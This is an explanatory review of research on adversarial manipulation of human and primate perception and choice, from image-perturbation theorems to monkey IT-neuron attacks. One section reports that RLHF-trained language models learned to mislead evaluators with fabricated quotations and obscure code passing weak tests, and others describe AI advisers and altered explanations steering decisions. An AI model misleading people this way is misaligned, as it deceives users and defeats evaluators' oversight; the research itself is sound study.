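Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a theorem that covers all possible images and so needs no assumption about natural ones. If a class contains at most half of all possible images, an attacker can change the label of nearly every image in it by altering a small share of the pixels. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, altering 367 of the 50,176 pixels is enough for 99% of the class. Dai and Gifford explicitly apply the theorem to a person labelling pictures on a monitor, with a record of past answers so that the same picture always gets the same label. If the person leaves static unlabelled, the labelled pictures make up less than half of all possible pictures, so the theorem applies to them.

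This is a proof about people, but a weak one. The 99% is a share of all possible labelled pictures, and photographs are such a tiny fraction of those that every photograph could belong to the remaining 1%. The changes can also be obvious. Dai and Gifford's example adds a line drawing of a parachute to another picture, which changes few pixels but gives viewers good reason to report a parachute. The theorem guarantees that the answer changes, but the new answer is not necessarily a mistake.

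The same difficulty affects the theorems of Shafahi and of Fawzi. Both apply to every labelling, including the correct one. If their assumptions held for photographs with tiny perturbations, a tiny perturbation could change the true category of most photographs. Hardly anyone believes this about cats and dogs, which is another reason to think that photographs do not satisfy the assumptions.

The argument from noise avoids this problem, since people do misread noisy pictures and the noise is truly Gaussian. But the theorem requires a fixed set of pictures that the viewer gets wrong, whereas human answers vary from one viewing to the next. A person with a 1% error rate might always misread the same 1% of noisy pictures, or might misread every picture on 1% of viewings. In the first case, at 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.1, half of the noisy pictures would be within 0.23 of one that the person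 always gets wrong. Spread evenly, that is less than a sixth of one brightness step per value, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store. It seems unlikely that such a small change could turn a reliable answer into a reliable error. The second case is therefore probably closer to the truth, and it leaves no fixed set of errors for an attacker to exploit. An experiment that showed people the same noisy pictures repeatedly could measure how much of their error is of each kind.

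Theorems about targeted errors need an even stronger assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that an attacker who chooses the wrong label in advance needs little extra distance, provided that every label covers a fixed minimum share of the cube. If that minimum is one in a thousand, the extra distance is about 1.5. A person would label almost none of the cube "crocodile", because nearly all possible pictures are static, so the result does not refute the crocodile conjecture.

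Even where a theorem applies, it proves only that a damaging input exists. Shafahi and colleagues note that finding one may be too hard in practice. They add that a classifier can avoid some errors by answering "I don't know", though that answer may satisfy an attacker. People can also say this in ordinary life, but forced-choice experiments don't allow it.

How often small changes to photographs mislead people has to be found by experiment, because the theorems do not prove that such changes must fool people and the later measurements do not show that people resist them. Tests published from 2023 have found small but real effects. The mathematics does undermine the idea that accuracy brings robustness. In the Gaussian case, enormous gains in accuracy barely increase the distance to the nearest error. On real photographs, two classifiers with the same ordinary error rate can have very different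 error rates under attack, depending on where their errors lie. No known theorem rules out a mind that resists small perturbations of photographs, but such a mind would need to make few errors and have them in the right places.

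## From 2020: opponents trained to steer human choices

Unlike the 2018 theorems, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides a method for finding inputs that make people err. The method is for people who make a long series of simple choices and learn from the results. Depending on the experiment, the paper's computer program controlled only when small rewards appeared, the order in which shapes appeared on a screen, or how much of an investment it paid back.

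### Practising on simulated people

A program that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than volunteers can give it, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to stand in for the volunteers. They used records of people doing each task without an adversary, and trained the network to predict each person's next choice from the earlier choices and their results. After every choice, the network updates its internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises what has happened to the person so far.

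Next they trained the adversary, a second network, by reinforcement learning. It tried different moves against the simulated person, received a score for how well the responses matched the researchers' goal, and became more likely to make high-scoring moves. In two of the three tasks, the adversary also had access to the simulated person's internal state. When the adversary later faced real people, the first network no longer made choices but updated its state from each player's choices, so the adversary could react to that player individually.

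This is a transfer attack, like the 2018 attack with altered cats and dogs, but the substitute is a model of how people behave in the task. The model can still be wrong, because it is trained on ordinary play and an adversary may steer people into situations that rarely arise there. The adversary also can't learn to exploit a human weakness that the model fails to reproduce, so these experiments again give only a lower bound on vulnerability.

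### Two buttons with equal rewards

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had devised the first task for a competition between researchers. A player chooses between two buttons 100 times and learns after each press whether it earned a cent. Before each press, the adversary places a reward on one button, both or neither. Its goal is to get the player to press one of the buttons, the target, as often as possible. But it must place exactly 25 rewards on each button over the whole game, so it can't simply place more rewards on the target.

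Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on Dan and Loewenstein's previously published data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

The method works because players see only the result for the button they press. Suppose a player is 80% likely to press the target next. The player then has an 80% chance of finding a reward placed on the target and a 20% chance of finding one placed on the other button. If the adversary could place all 50 rewards at such moments, the player would find on average 20 of the target's 25 rewards and 5 of the other button's 25.

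The adversary therefore had to establish a preference early and then exploit it. In simulated games, it began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally, which was enough to maintain the habit and saved rewards for later. Meanwhile, it used up the other button's rewards while the player was unlikely to press it. If the player pressed the other button, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other button once, find no reward and go straight back. For these players, the adversary placed a reward on the other button immediately after each try.

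These tactics depended on knowing how people behave. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and adjusts it after every result. That adversary made Q-learning choose the target 73.4% of the time, but made the network that imitated people choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data made Q-learning choose the target only 55.2% of the time. Both kinds of player were exploitable because they learned from rewards, but they had different weaknesses.

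The attack did not require machine learning, however. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-written rule that drew 69.8% of presses to the target among 262 players in the competition. The rule rewarded every second press of the target at first, then every third, up to every fifth. Pressing the other button suspended the pattern. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account of how the team designed the rule, the idea came from colleagues who had tried earlier versions and kept announcing that they had worked out the logic. The team concluded that people are drawn to regularity even when it brings no extra reward.

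The competition's organisers concluded instead, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), that mathematical models of choice were the most successful way to design schedules. The two conclusions probably concern different parts of the competition, since the hand-written rule adapted to each player and many entries were schedules fixed in advance. Either way, an attacker can produce a bias of this size by more than one method.

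### Whether the players made a mistake

The players in the two-button task may have done nothing wrong. They could judge the buttons only by the results of their own presses, and for most of them the target gave more rewards per press. Based on the averages that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report, players got roughly 19 rewards from 70 presses of the target (about 27%) and 6 or 7 from 30 presses of the other button (about 21%). Preferring the target was a sensible response to this evidence, even though the adversary had arranged it.

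The cost was also small. Players who made between 40% and 60% of their presses on the target found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6, a difference of about three cents. Many of the other button's rewards came at the end, when only players who were still exploring found them.

A player could have avoided being steered by tossing a coin before each press. They would then have chosen the target half the time and collected 25 of the 50 rewards on average, whatever the adversary did. The players who faced the hand-written rule also averaged about 25 rewards, so learning earned them no more than a coin would have. But when nobody is manipulating the game and one button pays 40% of the time while the other pays 10%, tossing a coin still earns only 25 rewards per 100 presses on average, whereas someone who quickly learns which button is better earns nearly 40. Learning works better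 in ordinary conditions, but it also gives the adversary something to exploit.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues later found that 36% of people resisted this kind of manipulation. Those people had been nearly indifferent between the options in ordinary play, which made them more like the coin. People's earlier behavior predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of 0.6 in absolute value, so an attacker who can observe people first could pick the easier targets.

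The two-button task thus shows that an adversary can control people's behaviour within a strict budget, but it is weak evidence that people make errors. The second experiment is better evidence of errors because its instructions specified the right answer.

### Errors of control and misplaced trust

In the second task, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. The first shape appeared in 90% of the 350 trials, so pressing became a habit that they occasionally failed to suppress. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It had no information about the individual player, so it had to find an order that would cause people in general to make mistakes.

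Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139. People made an average of 11.7 errors against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to make errors, but didn't bunch them together, because that would probably have put people on their guard.

The effect is statistically clear but modest. Even if all 2.2 extra errors involved the 35 rare shapes, people went wrong on only about 6% more of them. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the figures describe reasonably attentive people. They argue that the task is so simple that any significant change is an achievement. A better attack may also exist, because this one could not react to a player's mistakes.

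The third experiment was a game of trust with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any number x of them to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount, and the partner returns a share r of the tripled sum. The investor ends the round with

20 − x + 3rx.

Investing therefore pays only if the partner returns more than a third. An investor who sends 10 units ends with 32.5 if the partner returns three-quarters, but only 17.5 if the partner returns a quarter.

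People played the investor, and the adversary played the partner. The researchers first trained the network on data from 232 people whose partner had returned random shares. They then built two adversaries. One tried to earn as much as possible for itself and faced 209 people. The other tried to equalize the two sides' total earnings and faced 155.

The selfish adversary earned significantly more than either the random partner or the fair adversary (P < 0.001). It began with generous repayments and sharply reduced them once people were investing more. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them. In the last round, when trust could no longer earn it anything, it returned nothing. This resembles the wire, a con in which the gang lets the mark win a small bet before taking a large one. The program learned the tactic from records of people's investments,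 without any description of a confidence trick.

The fair adversary also achieved its goal, leaving a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the random partner did. Like the other adversary, it started generously, but it later returned about 30% of the tripled sum when people invested around half their money, which leaves both sides with about 20 units. Trusting a partner that had repaid generously helped people in this version but cost them money in the other. An investor who had seen only the early rounds would have found it hard to tell the two adversaries apart.

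### Altered explanations of AI advice

Researchers have since used the same approach on judgements about other people. Some AI systems that advise on decisions explain their advice by scoring how strongly each fact about the case counted for or against the recommendation. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested whether an attacker could bias people by changing only these scores.

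The four tasks were to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was politically biased, and whether a text was toxic. Li and Yin first recorded how 42 to 80 people per task responded to AI recommendations and explanations, and trained a small network to predict their decisions. The network was right 65% to 79% of the time. They then used its gradient to search for explanation scores eᵢ that would make a chosen decision as likely as possible. They required the sum Σeᵢ to have the same sign as the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation still seemed to support it. The attack needed no access to the AI that gave the advice.

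The chosen decisions were discriminatory. For example, the altered scores encouraged people to judge that men had high incomes and women did not, or that black defendants would reoffend and white ones would not. In the main test, 310 people saw altered explanations and 603 saw genuine ones, with the same AI recommendations for each task. Li and Yin compared how unequally people's false positives and false negatives fell on the two groups. With altered explanations, the inequality was significantly greater in false positives for income and reoffending, and in false negatives for political bias. The evidence for toxicity was weaker (p < 0.1).

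People rated the altered explanations as just as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the genuine ones. Li and Yin take this to mean that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. That is plausible, but the ratings don't directly test whether people suspected manipulation. The experiment also had no control like the flipped perturbation in the 2018 image study. A group shown random scores would have shown how much of the unfairness came from the optimisation and how much from losing an accurate explanation, which may lead people to fall back on their own stereotypes.

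Some of the effect must come from the optimisation, because Li and Yin could also use it to help people. When they chose the scores to encourage decisions that were probably correct, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. Participants didn't notice that manipulation either.

### Answers trained to win approval

Researchers chose the goals for Dezfouli's adversary and the altered explanations. But a language model trained on human approval can come to mislead people without anyone wanting it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the training can reward those too.

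In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in two tasks. In the first, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. The 35 hired evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in the programming language, had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

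For each task, the evaluators judged answers that models gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which answers were which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of approval: a set of judgements of similar arguments, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models.

| Task and source of approval | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
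|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers had barely become more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed.

In Wen and colleagues' study, the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. The evaluators did not make less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task whether the model's answers came from before or after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it. When the researchers instead rewarded models for correct answers, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less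 often.

After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing made-up evidence. In one case, a model made up quotations with precise figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited the figures as a reason to agree. The models' programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the official tests, while the program written by the model before RLHF passed 58% and had an error that was easier to find.

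Nobody set out to mislead the evaluators, so these answers are not adversarial inputs in the strict sense, unlike a phishing email or political message that someone asks a model to write. But the training favoured whatever answers the evaluators approved, much as natural selection favours cuckoo eggs that hosts accept.

The experiment has two important limits. First, evaluators had only three minutes, while the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), which most people need around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators could check an argument against parts of the passage at best, and might have done much better with more time, as people did with the altered photographs. Second, the programming task used no human ratings in training. The researchers had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest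 official tests. This reward matched human ratings almost as well as two people's ratings matched each other, but it built a known human weakness into the training. The Chatbot Arena results are therefore more informative, since developers do use preferences of that kind.

### How well people detect wrong answers now

The models in the 2024 experiment were small, and evaluators saw each answer only once. Later studies have examined conversations with stronger models. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomised experiment with 233 participants that AI could manipulate people's financial and emotional decisions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them.

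In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. A notice warned the students that the adviser might be wrong. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student.

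On the fifth question, students whose adviser had always been right switched to its answer 95% of the time. Students whose adviser had been wrong all four times still switched 61% of the time, well above the 40% or so expected by chance given how unsure they were. They had noticed its errors, and by the fourth conversation they were accepting its answer only 35% of the time when it disagreed with them. But they had felt sure about the first four questions, with an average confidence of 91%, while their confidence on the fifth averaged only 21%.

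People followed helpful advisers more often than unhelpful ones only when they got feedback. Across the four experiments, people who learned the correct answers followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, they followed helpful advisers 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. A false claim was generally as persuasive as a true one unless the person was already confident. This is a serious weakness because people mostly ask for advice about things they don't know, and they often don't find out afterwards whether the advice was right.

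Jones and colleagues also found that people who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, resisted persuasion best. This is some evidence that a habit of thinking things through helps, though the questionnaire does not measure intelligence. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

Expertise offers partial protection. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI system whose judgements sometimes contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. But they seldom changed their ratings in response to the AI. They revised 21% of the 312 ratings where the AI's judgement contained a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions, about 11 ratings, were in the wrong direction. Their reluctance also limited the benefit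 of good advice, since they revised just 17% of their ratings when the AI was right. The 44% measures how well the experts caught errors that nobody had optimised to persuade them, and a determined adversary would probably get more past them.

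## From 2020: images optimised against neurons in the monkey brain

Dezfouli and colleagues had to learn about people from their choices, which reveal little about how the brain arrived at them. Electrodes in the visual cortex give more information because they record how strongly many groups of neurons respond to each picture. From 2020, researchers used such recordings to approximate the gradient, which they could not get directly from a brain.

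They begin with a network trained to classify photographs. They show a monkey a large number of pictures, record how a neuron responds to each one, and look for a set of weights w such that

r(x) ≈ w · φ(x),

where r(x) is the neuron's response to picture x and φ(x) is the list of activity values that x produces in a late layer of the network. The network and the weights together predict the response to any picture. They also supply a gradient, so the researchers can run a white-box attack on the model and show the result to the monkey. For the brain this is still a transfer attack, and its success depends on how well the model imitates the neuron.

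The experiments target the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Many neurons there respond strongly to particular kinds of things, such as faces.

### Human faces that pass for monkey faces

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, fitted a network to 22 face-selective neurons in one macaque. They then altered photographs of human faces until the model's predicted response matched the neurons' average response to monkey faces. For comparison, they blended each human face with the most similar of 250 monkey faces, and used the same kind of attack as in 2018 on an ensemble of 14 networks.

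The budgets were large, with a typical change per pixel (root mean square) of 14 to 28 steps out of 255, or an ℓ2 length of about 22 to 43 for a colour image of the usual size. The upper limit was enough to turn a typical human face into an even blend of itself and the most similar monkey face.

People recruited online saw each picture for at least a second, with no masks afterwards. When the largest changes were allowed, they classified 64% of the human faces altered through the neuron model as monkeys, compared with at most 14% of those given untargeted distortions of the same size. Plain blending did significantly worse than the neuron model, and the attack on the 14 networks was mostly ineffective. Recordings from one monkey's brain had therefore helped the researchers to fool people, which attacking image classifiers alone had mostly failed to do. The neuron model had this advantage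 only on this task. Blending worked best for making monkey faces look human and random patterns look like faces, fooling people on 77% and 94% of the pictures respectively.

The evidence from the monkeys' own neurons is weaker. Yuan and colleagues recorded from the face-selective areas of two monkeys as they looked at the pictures. A classifier trained on these recordings could tell whether a monkey was looking at an unaltered human or monkey face about 98% of the time. It classified only 19% of the faces altered through the neuron model as monkeys. The most successful method, which used a network trained to translate human faces into monkey faces, reached 21%, but its perturbations reached 16% even when the researchers flipped them upside down. Pictures that shifted the neurons' activity further tended to fool more people. The monkeys only had to look, so the experiment does not show what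 they took the pictures to be.

The study also compared people with networks. The mean squared change needed to fool people half the time was 750 for human faces, compared with 2.1 for the networks. Yuan and colleagues describe the networks' thresholds as more than 100 times lower, but squaring exaggerates the difference. In terms of ℓ2 length, which most other studies use, the ratio is √(750/2.1), or about 19. Yuan and colleagues add that their original ratio is probably too high, since they could search for the networks' weaknesses much more easily.

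The model they used in place of the brain was also poor. In one place the paper reports that it explained 40% of the variance, and in another it reports a correlation of 0.4, which would be 16% of the variance. In a separate analysis, models fitted only to ordinary pictures were bad at predicting the neurons' responses to altered ones. An attacker who optimises images against such a model moves them away from the kind it predicts accurately.

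### Six days of attacks on 21 sites

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, dealt with this problem by refitting the model to the results of each attack. They also allowed only much smaller perturbations, up to an ℓ2 length of 10.

They implanted two electrode arrays in the IT cortex of a macaque and studied 21 recording sites, each of which picks up several neighbouring neurons. They defined the sensitivity of site i as

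sᵢ(ε) = (1/σᵢ) · mean over x of max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here rᵢ(x) is the site's response to photograph x, δ is the perturbation, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst perturbation within the budget changes the response by as much as it typically varies between photographs.

On the first day, the model consisted of an adversarially trained network with random weights connecting it to the 21 sites. For each site, the researchers computed one perturbation to raise the predicted response and another to lower it, and kept whichever had the larger predicted effect. The monkey then saw the original and altered photographs in random order for about five hours. Each appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the researchers counted the nerve impulses, or spikes, between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it first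 appeared. Overnight they retrained the model on all these responses, and the next day they used it to attack a new set of photographs.

They repeated this for six days. At the smallest budget, ε = 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. The attacks had a much larger effect than random noise or blending with another photograph, which helps explain why researchers had not expected these neurons to be so sensitive.

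Neural responses vary even when the picture stays the same, so the absolute difference between two responses is almost never zero. To avoid counting this noise as an effect, Guo and colleagues added a change to the total if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and subtracted it if it went the other way. Random changes then cancel out, and any wrong predictions make the sites seem less sensitive than they are.

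The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary image classifier, measured in the layer just before its final decision, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The researchers had full access to the networks they attacked, but could attack the brain only through an imperfect model of it. A better attack on the brain could only widen the gap between the sites and the adversarially trained networks. It would also narrow the gap with the ordinary classifier, which weakens the first result.

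Small perturbations could also override a site's preferences. The researchers found which of 1,000 categories each site responded to most and least, then altered photographs from the least preferred category. Across 17 sites, a perturbation with an average length of 4.0, or under 3 steps out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly, was enough to raise the response to the level of the most preferred category. At a length of 10, the altered photographs produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the preferred category, though they usually did not look like members of it. This stronger response resembles gulls' preference for oversized model eggs over their own, except that people can easily see that those eggs are too large.

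A perturbation of length 1 is smaller than the change made by turning a single pixel from black to white, which has a length of 1.73. In a test of whether such perturbations are visible, 50 people judged whether two briefly shown photographs were identical. They were 51% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. They were paying attention, since they scored 97% when the photographs were obviously different.

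The study covers a small part of one animal's brain, but the weakness was general within it. Every site was sensitive, and the researchers could find effective perturbations for most of the photographs they examined closely.

### Why the stand-in network matters

Guo and colleagues compared many networks before choosing an adversarially trained one as their starting point. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested this choice by fitting an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one to the same neurons in the IT cortex of a macaque. The two networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in graded steps intended to raise or lower the neurons' responses. The average correlation between intended and actual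 responses was 0.86 for pictures made with the adversarially trained network and 0.47 for those made with the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, found a possible reason by fitting networks to brain scans of four people. Perturbations built against one ordinary network had little effect on the others, although all of these networks predicted the scans well. Perturbations built against adversarially trained networks transferred better, and larger ones changed the pictures recognisably. For example, perturbations meant to raise activity in a face-selective area made the pictures look more like faces. McNeal and Ratan Murty have not yet measured anyone's brain responses to these pictures.

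These results strengthen the suspicion that the 2018 attack by Elsayed and colleagues had a small effect on people partly because it relied mainly on ordinary networks.

### Whether fragile neurons make a fragile animal

Guo and colleagues called their result an "apparent paradox", because primate vision seems robust while the neurons it depends on are not. They suggested that primates may not be robust at recognising objects after all, or that the brain may correct the neurons' errors, either by combining many IT neurons or at a later stage.

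Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox. There would be one only if a few neurons determined which category the animal sees. If the category depends on a large population of neurons, an attacker can change one neuron's response drastically without changing what the animal sees. They argue that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

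A simple calculation supports both points. Suppose that an animal decides by adding up the responses of 1,000 neurons that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, so that the total has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. An attack that shifts one neuron by 3 moves the total by less than a tenth of its standard deviation. But an attack that shifts every neuron by only 0.1 in the same direction moves the total by 100, or more than three standard deviations. This would probably change the decision, even though each neuron would look robust on its own.

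The comment is right that fragile neurons do not prove that the animal is fragile, but they don't show that it is robust either. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the altered photographs did not fool the monkey, although nobody had asked it to identify them. Their conclusion that IT cortex spreads category information over many neurons depends on that assumption.

The result matters more for engineers who hoped to gain robustness by copying the brain. Copying can still help an ordinary network. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites work in which training networks to match monkey IT activity made them more robust and their behaviour more like people's. But if the neurons are no more robust than the best networks, training a network to match individual neurons is unlikely to add much beyond adversarial training.

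### Controlling several sites at once

If perception depends on a population of neurons, an attacker needs to control that population. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried this in three macaques, usually at about ten neural sites at a time. On the first day they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs, and overnight they fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses. On the second day they showed the monkeys new photographs, with and without perturbations.

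The responses of n sites form a point in n-dimensional space, and a perturbation moves that point by some vector Δ. If the researchers want to move it in direction u, a vector of length 1, the intended effect is Δ · u. The side effect is whatever remains, scaled for the number of sites:

‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1).

They measured both in standard deviations of the normal responses, so that about 4 units cover a site's usual range from lowest to highest.

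In one experiment, the researchers tried to raise activity at one of seven sites without changing the other six. They targeted three sites in turn, and activity at these rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 units, while the untargeted sites changed little. One of the three normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second and averaged 514 when targeted. For more complicated goals involving several sites, the intended effect averaged 2.7 units, about 2.6 times the side effect. The results were weaker than the model had predicted.

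They also imitated natural viewing by showing eight parts of a scene one after another, each for about 180 milliseconds, as if the monkey were looking around. The perturbations worked about as well as before. But the monkeys were holding their gaze still, and the researchers had computed every perturbation in advance. In the model, no single perturbation works on all pictures, so an attacker facing a freely moving eye would have to predict each glance and compute a new perturbation in time.

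Gaziv and colleagues judged the perturbations to be nearly invisible, but left their effect on perception and behaviour to future work. They suggest that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to the same percept. If so, an attacker could change the neural activity a great deal without changing what the animal sees, just as physically different lights, called metamers, can look the same colour. They also estimate that IT cortex has about 10 million neurons, so controlling ten sites may be weak evidence about controlling the whole area.

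### From neurons to choices

Stimulating IT cortex directly provides some evidence that its activity affects what an animal sees. Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, trained macaques to report when pulses of light activated neurons in their IT cortex. They then used machine learning to create distorted pictures that the animals could not tell apart from the effect of the stimulation. Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptography of face neurons*, have since extended the method to neurons that respond to faces. These results suggest that later stages of the brain do not correct every disturbance in IT cortex. But light activates neighbouring neurons together, possibly in patterns that no picture would produce.

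Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tried to push monkeys' choices in a planned direction. A monkey saw a picture and then chose which of two others was more like it. On half of the trials, the researchers passed a current through an electrode in the monkey's IT cortex. They had used a model to select the electrodes and pictures that should shift the choice most.

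In the first experiment, predicted and actual shifts were correlated in both monkeys (0.58 and 0.53), but the average shift was not significantly different from zero. In the second, which used nine sites in one monkey, the average shift was significant (p = 0.043), but the correlation fell to 0.09 (Mehrer and colleagues, 2025 preprint). Mehrer and colleagues mainly blame the deteriorating signal from the implants, which they have since removed. They also made no comparison with randomly chosen electrodes and pictures, so the experiment is only a promising start.

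An electric current is also not an adversarial input in the sense used here, because someone who can stimulate the brain directly is like the intruder who alters the numbers stored in a network.

Researchers can control a few sites in IT cortex with small perturbations, but the experiments that showed this did not test whether the animal then misidentifies the picture. Yuan and colleagues found that people misidentified pictures, but only with perturbations large enough to see. A direct test would ask a monkey to name the category of photographs optimised against its own neurons, with equally large but harmless perturbations as a control. Guo and colleagues proposed repeating their cycle of attack and refitting with behavioural responses in place of neural ones. Other researchers have since used adversarially trained networks to attack people's category judgements without recording from any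 neurons.

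## From 2023: small image changes that shift what people see in ordinary viewing

In 2018, altered photographs misled people who saw them for 63 milliseconds before a mask appeared. The perturbations were large enough to notice, and people rarely view pictures so briefly. Two studies published in 2023 came closer to ordinary viewing. Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked and found that much smaller perturbations slightly biased their judgments. Gaziv and colleagues showed each picture for a fifth of a second without a mask, allowed larger perturbations and used adversarially trained networks to design them. Their participants usually failed to name the animal in the original photograph.

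### Two versions of one photograph

When a photograph plainly shows a dog, people answer "dog", and a faint hint of something else is unlikely to change their answer. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asking which looked more like a given kind of object, such as a cat. The original object is equally clear in both versions, so only the perturbations can influence the choice.

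The researchers designed the perturbations to fool six networks at once, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. Because participants would view the images at home, on different screens and from different distances, the researchers looked for perturbations that still fooled the networks after random rotation, resizing and shifting. Each participant made 96 choices, mixed with 8 easy checks, such as an unaltered dog next to an unaltered cat. The session ended early for anyone who failed one check, or two in experiment 4.

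| Experiment | The two versions, with "cat" as the example | Participants | Average bias above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat altered to look more like a cat to the networks, and the same cat altered to look less like one | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
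| 4 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The question in Experiment 2 is a natural one, since one picture of a cat can look more typical than another. But a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, or less cat-like by blurring it.

The mirrored perturbation in experiment 3 has the same strength and texture as the original, so neither strength nor texture can explain a preference. It is a stricter control than the upside-down perturbations of 2018 because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. However, equally strong perturbations may not be equally visible on a photograph. People found the versions altered towards the named class more distorted, but a further test indicated that they did not base their choices on this.

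Experiment 4 deals with both problems by changing the question. Participants chose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted version would match the networks on one question but not the other, averaging 50% agreement. The question is a strange one, though, because neither version of an omelette looks like a cat.

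In all three experiments, people were biased in the direction the networks predicted, for every class tested. The bias grew with the budget and was still detectable at 2 steps. Images that more strongly affected a network not used in the attack also tended to affect people more, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29).

The smallest perturbations biased people's choices only very slightly. In experiment 4, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to build the attack did so 85.3% of the time. A person who noticed a real difference in 4% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 52%. By the same calculation, the network's score corresponds to noticing a difference in 71% of the pairs.

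Only a large group can reveal such a small effect. If the four budgets came up equally often, each person made 24 choices at the smallest one, and the share of heads in 24 coin tosses typically varies by about 10 percentage points. Together, the 389 people made about 9,300 choices, which reduces the chance variation to about half a point.

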